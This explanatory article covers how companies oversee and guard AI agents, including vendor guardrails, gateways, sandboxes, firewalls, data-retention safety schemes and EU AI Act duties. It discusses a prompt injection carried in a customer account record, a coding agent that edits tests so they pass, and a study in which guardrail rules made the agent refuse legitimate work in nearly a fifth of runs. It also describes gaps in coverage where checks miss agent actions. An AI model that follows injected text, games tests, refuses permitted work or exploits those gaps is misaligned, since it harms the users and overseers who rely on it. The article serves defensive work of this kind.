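The launches in late 2026 did more to help companies see their agents than to filter content. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that customers had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for overseeing agents, including those from other companies. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) also mentions a standalone Azure AI Gateway. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), AWS introduced two tools at its December conference: Bedrock Gateway, which controls who may use which model and how much they may spend, and a feature that finds agents running inside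 an organisation. These tools can help a company discover an agent that has no guardrail, but as reported, none of them automatically applies Bedrock's or Foundry's existing guardrails to it.

AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a summary on a news aggregation site, describes two new AWS checks that take earlier turns into account, one for prompt attacks and one for security threats. But the application has to supply the earlier turns and act on the result, so the checks don't cover applications that never call them.

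### Four agents outside the usual path

Which control still works depends on where the model runs and where the action takes place.

| Agent | Who can read the model traffic | Where a check can still stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent running shell commands on a laptop | The model provider, plus a platform or proxy if the traffic goes through it | The harness, a sandbox, the operating system or the network |
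| An agent using a self-hosted open-weight model | The company itself and any filter service it calls | The harness or a gateway in front of the tools |
| An agent working across two clouds | Each platform, for its own part | The gateway in front of each tool, or the tool itself |
| An agent using a tool inside the provider's service | The provider, plus whoever relays the request | The provider's service, or the customer's gateway if the tool sits behind one |

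A programmer at the shop asks a coding agent on a laptop to clean up a test database, and the model returns a request to run a script called cleanup.py. The provider's classifier can read that request and will probably classify it as harmless. Whether the script deletes the test database or the real one depends on the file and on the login stored on the laptop. A filter on model traffic will have received the script's text if the agent wrote it, but not if the agent downloaded the script and ran it without reading it. AgentCore Gateway can't stop the command either, because it runs locally.

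Microsoft is adding controls on the device itself. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* reports that Windows now has containers for agents and can apply Agent 365 policies on each device.

Amazon's new Ergo model has open weights, so the shop could download it and run it on its own servers. No provider would then run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, although its training may still lead it to refuse some requests. The shop can send each prompt and answer to Bedrock Guardrails with the ApplyGuardrail function, but its own application has to act on the result. Google's Model Armor can screen exchanges between an agent on Google's platform and a model running on vLLM, a common program for serving open models, unless they are streamed.

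Self-hosting has one advantage for filtering: it gives the shop access to the model's activations. If the shop has the engineers and enough examples, it could train a probe like those Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. The $200 refund limit needs no change, because a permission rule at the gateway works the same way whichever model generated the call.

Suppose the complaints agent runs on AWS. It refunds the price of a kettle and also asks a shipping agent on Google's platform to send a replacement. Each platform's rules allow the action taken on it, but the customer gets both a new kettle and a refund. AgentCore's session history doesn't include what the shipping agent did, and Model Armor has no rule against shipping a kettle. The shop could catch the problem if both tools checked its order database before acting.

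A shared inventory at least shows that both agents exist. The Scale Factory, a consultancy, describes an AWS catalogue that can list agents hosted on AWS, on other clouds or on a company's own machines. Each listing includes the agent's owner and capabilities, but listing an agent doesn't route its traffic through a guardrail.

**Some tools run inside the provider's service.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports server-side tool execution with AgentCore Gateway* (2026) describes a design in which the application makes a single request, and Bedrock finds the available tools, offers them to the model and runs the ones the model chooses. The shop's harness doesn't receive each call for approval before it runs, so a refund check there would come too late. The shop can instead attach its refund rule at AgentCore Gateway, which sits in front of these tools. Anthropic's web search has no such place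 for a customer's rule, because Anthropic runs both the model and the tool. The shop's most dependable control over web search is to leave it switched off for agents that don't need it.

### Checks inside the application

The application's own code can cover all the tools it runs if developers put the checks in the right places, but they can easily miss one. According to OpenAI's guide to guardrails in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Tool guardrails run on the function tools to which a developer has attached them.

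Suppose a reception agent at the shop hands complaints to a refund agent, which passes the result to an agent that writes the reply. The input guardrail checks the customer's message to the reception agent but not what the refund agent receives, including the hostile delivery note from the account record. OpenAI therefore recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, here the refund tool.

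A developer can save time by running an input guardrail in parallel with the agent, but the agent may then start work before the guardrail finishes. OpenAI recommends the slower, blocking setting when starting the agent would be costly or risky.

A developer can require human approval for sensitive actions. For example, when the model proposes a large refund, the run stops before the tool executes and returns a saved state. A manager approves or rejects the refund, and the application resumes the same run, even if the decision comes the next day. If every $20 refund needs approval, the manager will probably start approving them without reading, so the shop should reserve approval for the few refunds that a fixed rule can't settle.

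OpenAI gives stricter advice for authorised cybersecurity work. A separate reviewer should compare each proposed action with the written scope of the job, and the application should block the action if the reviewer doesn't respond. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, but applications that other companies build with the SDK don't inherit it and have to add their own.

### Rules learned from an agent's failures

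A developer also has to know which failures to guard against. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 guardrails for a coding agent from documented failures. They started with 642 failures across 382 tasks, wrote the guardrails from the 461 failures in 282 of those tasks, and kept the other 100 tasks for testing.

Each rule states when and at which stage of the work it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. In one simplified example, when a test exposes a bug in a program, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless the user asked for the test to be corrected. It should fix the program and run the test again. Before each instruction, the agent loads only the rules for the type of work at hand.

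Dai and Wang ran each test task three times with the rules and three times without, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Every task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| It handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
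| It completed all the legitimate work that was feasible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| It refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| It succeeded on every count | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules added 2.5% to the cost of a run, which is little for such a large reduction in abnormal behaviour. But in almost one run in five, they led the agent to refuse work that it could have done safely. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, though this could be due to chance.

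These figures don't describe ordinary use, because each task contained a trap and all the runs used the same software project. The three reviewers could also see from the record which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgement. Their close agreement doesn't rule out bias, because they could have shared the same expectation.

The study's guardrails are text in the model's context. They don't change the agent's permissions or intercept its commands, so an agent can read a rule and break it anyway. Abnormal behaviour still occurred in 80 of the 300 runs with rules. This method is useful for improving an agent's habits, such as leaving tests alone, but it is too weak to be the only protection for the shop's customer database.

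### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do, even if the agent ignores its instructions. If the programmer's coding agent runs in a sandbox that contains only the project files and the test database's password, cleanup.py can't delete the real database whatever its code contains, so nobody has to judge whether the command looks harmful.

How much a sandbox protects depends on what runs inside it. The documentation for Strands Agents, AWS's open-source agent toolkit, describes two patterns. A company can run the whole agent inside the sandbox, or keep the agent's main program on a trusted machine and send only commands, code and file operations to the sandbox. The toolkit uses the second pattern, which keeps the main program's data away from code the model writes. However, a tool that a developer runs in the main program still has the same access as that program.

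Strands Box, AWS's sandbox for Macs, can also apply rules about the order of events. The AWS Open Source Blog presents it as a response to the broad access people give coding assistants and other ready-made agents. Strands Box enforces the rules on the laptop, so they cover actions that never reach AgentCore. This closes much of the gap in the laptop case, but only if the company gets its programmers to use the sandbox.

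Some companies build their own emergency controls. Delta Air Lines built a switch at its gateway that blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. The switch can limit the damage from a malfunctioning agent, but it acts only after the scores have changed.

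### Network controls, and one vendor's case against Google

A network firewall can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address, regardless of which program opened the connection. Aviatrix, which sells such firewalls, argues that Google's platform lacks this control. Google runs the agents in a project that it manages itself, and Aviatrix says the customer's security tools cannot inspect or block the agents' outgoing calls there. Aviatrix also says Model Armor and Agent Gateway inspect prompts and responses but don't govern calls to outside tools.

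Google's documentation contradicts part of this. Agent Gateway can send MCP tool calls and their results to Model Armor, including calls to outside servers. Hemrajani also says customers can route all agent traffic on Google Cloud through the gateway and prevent agents from reaching unauthorised third-party endpoints. Aviatrix's own product routes an agent's traffic through a connection that Google provides into the customer's network, so Google does give customers a place to enforce rules.

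Aviatrix has a better case on two narrower points. Model Armor doesn't read formats outside its list, so it may miss data that a script sends another way. Google's tools also don't give a company one policy for agents on several clouds. Aviatrix concedes that Google's Secure Web Proxy can restrict agents to approved addresses, but objects that a company must set it up region by region and can use it only on Google Cloud.

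Aviatrix's alternative blocks every outgoing connection by default, and the customer lists the tools and data sources that agents may contact. A separate rule blocks and logs attempts to reach model providers that the company hasn't approved. This would catch the team at the shop that calls OpenAI with its own key, if its traffic passes through the firewall. Aviatrix calls this product AgentGuard, but it is unrelated to Dai and Wang's study.

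An approved address can still carry something harmful. Aviatrix gives the example of a code-hosting site that holds both a safe file and a compromised one. The firewall has to decrypt the traffic to tell them apart, and in Aviatrix's design only the version for agents on Google's Kubernetes service does so. A firewall also can't catch the $900 refund if the shop has approved the payment company's address.

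### Data leaves before the provider can filter it

A model provider's filter can prevent a harmful answer but not disclosure to the provider itself, because the filter runs after the text arrives. If an employee pastes a list of 5,000 customers into a chat with Claude, a classifier scores the text and the provider might refuse to answer, but the list has already left the company. Netskope makes this argument for its own product, and the order of events supports it on this point.

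To keep the list inside the company, the shop has to check the text on the employee's device, in the application or on its own network. A proxy that another company hosts has a similar weakness, because that company receives the list first. With a guardrail on Bedrock, the list still leaves the shop, but it reaches no new company if the shop already stores its customer records with AWS. The guardrail can also mask the records before the model receives them.

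Disclosing data to a provider can have legal consequences even if the provider never misuses it. Netskope cites United States v. Heppner, a February 2026 case in which a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because he had been communicating with a third party.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets special terms for the company's most capable models, which in November 2026 were Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. By default, Anthropic requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers these models. They are then deleted automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption from this requirement for their own internal applications, but the classifiers that act during a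 conversation still apply.

Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it required data retention because serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each exchange immediately can't connect them. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models under this policy and that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of them.

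The title of Willing's article describes a bigger change than Anthropic eventually made. Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 23 November 2026. As Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers who use EFS must still keep the data for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the records from time to time. If the software finds a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the conversations that triggered the alert.

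The beta doesn't yet work in Microsoft Foundry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main Messages API but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). A company that adopts EFS for its chatbot could therefore still be leaving documents with Anthropic through another feature.

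OpenAI is testing a different system, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying prompts or answers. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide the text from itself even during processing. If that works, the provider would learn less from the customer list, whereas EFS and zero retention only affect what happens to the list after the provider's systems have processed it.

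### Who writes the rule, holds the log and answers for a failure

A provider writes the rule for its own filter and decides what to record. A platform supplies the classifier for its guardrail, and the shop chooses the settings. The shop writes its own refund limit, so if the limit is wrong, the gateway will still enforce it and the shop will lose the money.

Exame reports that EFS stores its safety records in a protected format, so a customer can hold the records without its own staff being able to read them directly. The shop therefore needs its own record of the tool calls, the rules in force and any approvals in case the refund agent pays the wrong person. AWS has announced Assurance, a service that collects evidence for compliance reviews, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*. Such a service can only collect what the company's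 systems have recorded.

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. If the shop builds a refund agent on Claude, Anthropic is the provider of the model, while the shop can be both the provider and the deployer of the agent. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides whether a customer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments normally would be.

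The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

| Role | Main duties | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it. For models with systemic risk, also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
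| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, supply instructions, and monitor the system in use | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents | The same dates as for the provider |

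The shop keeps these duties even if it buys a guardrail from a vendor. If it deploys a credit agent, it has to name people who can oversee the agent and give them the authority to intervene, even if the cloud platform filters every prompt. It also has to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The 30 days of encrypted records that EFS requires would be too short, and the shop's own staff couldn't read them.
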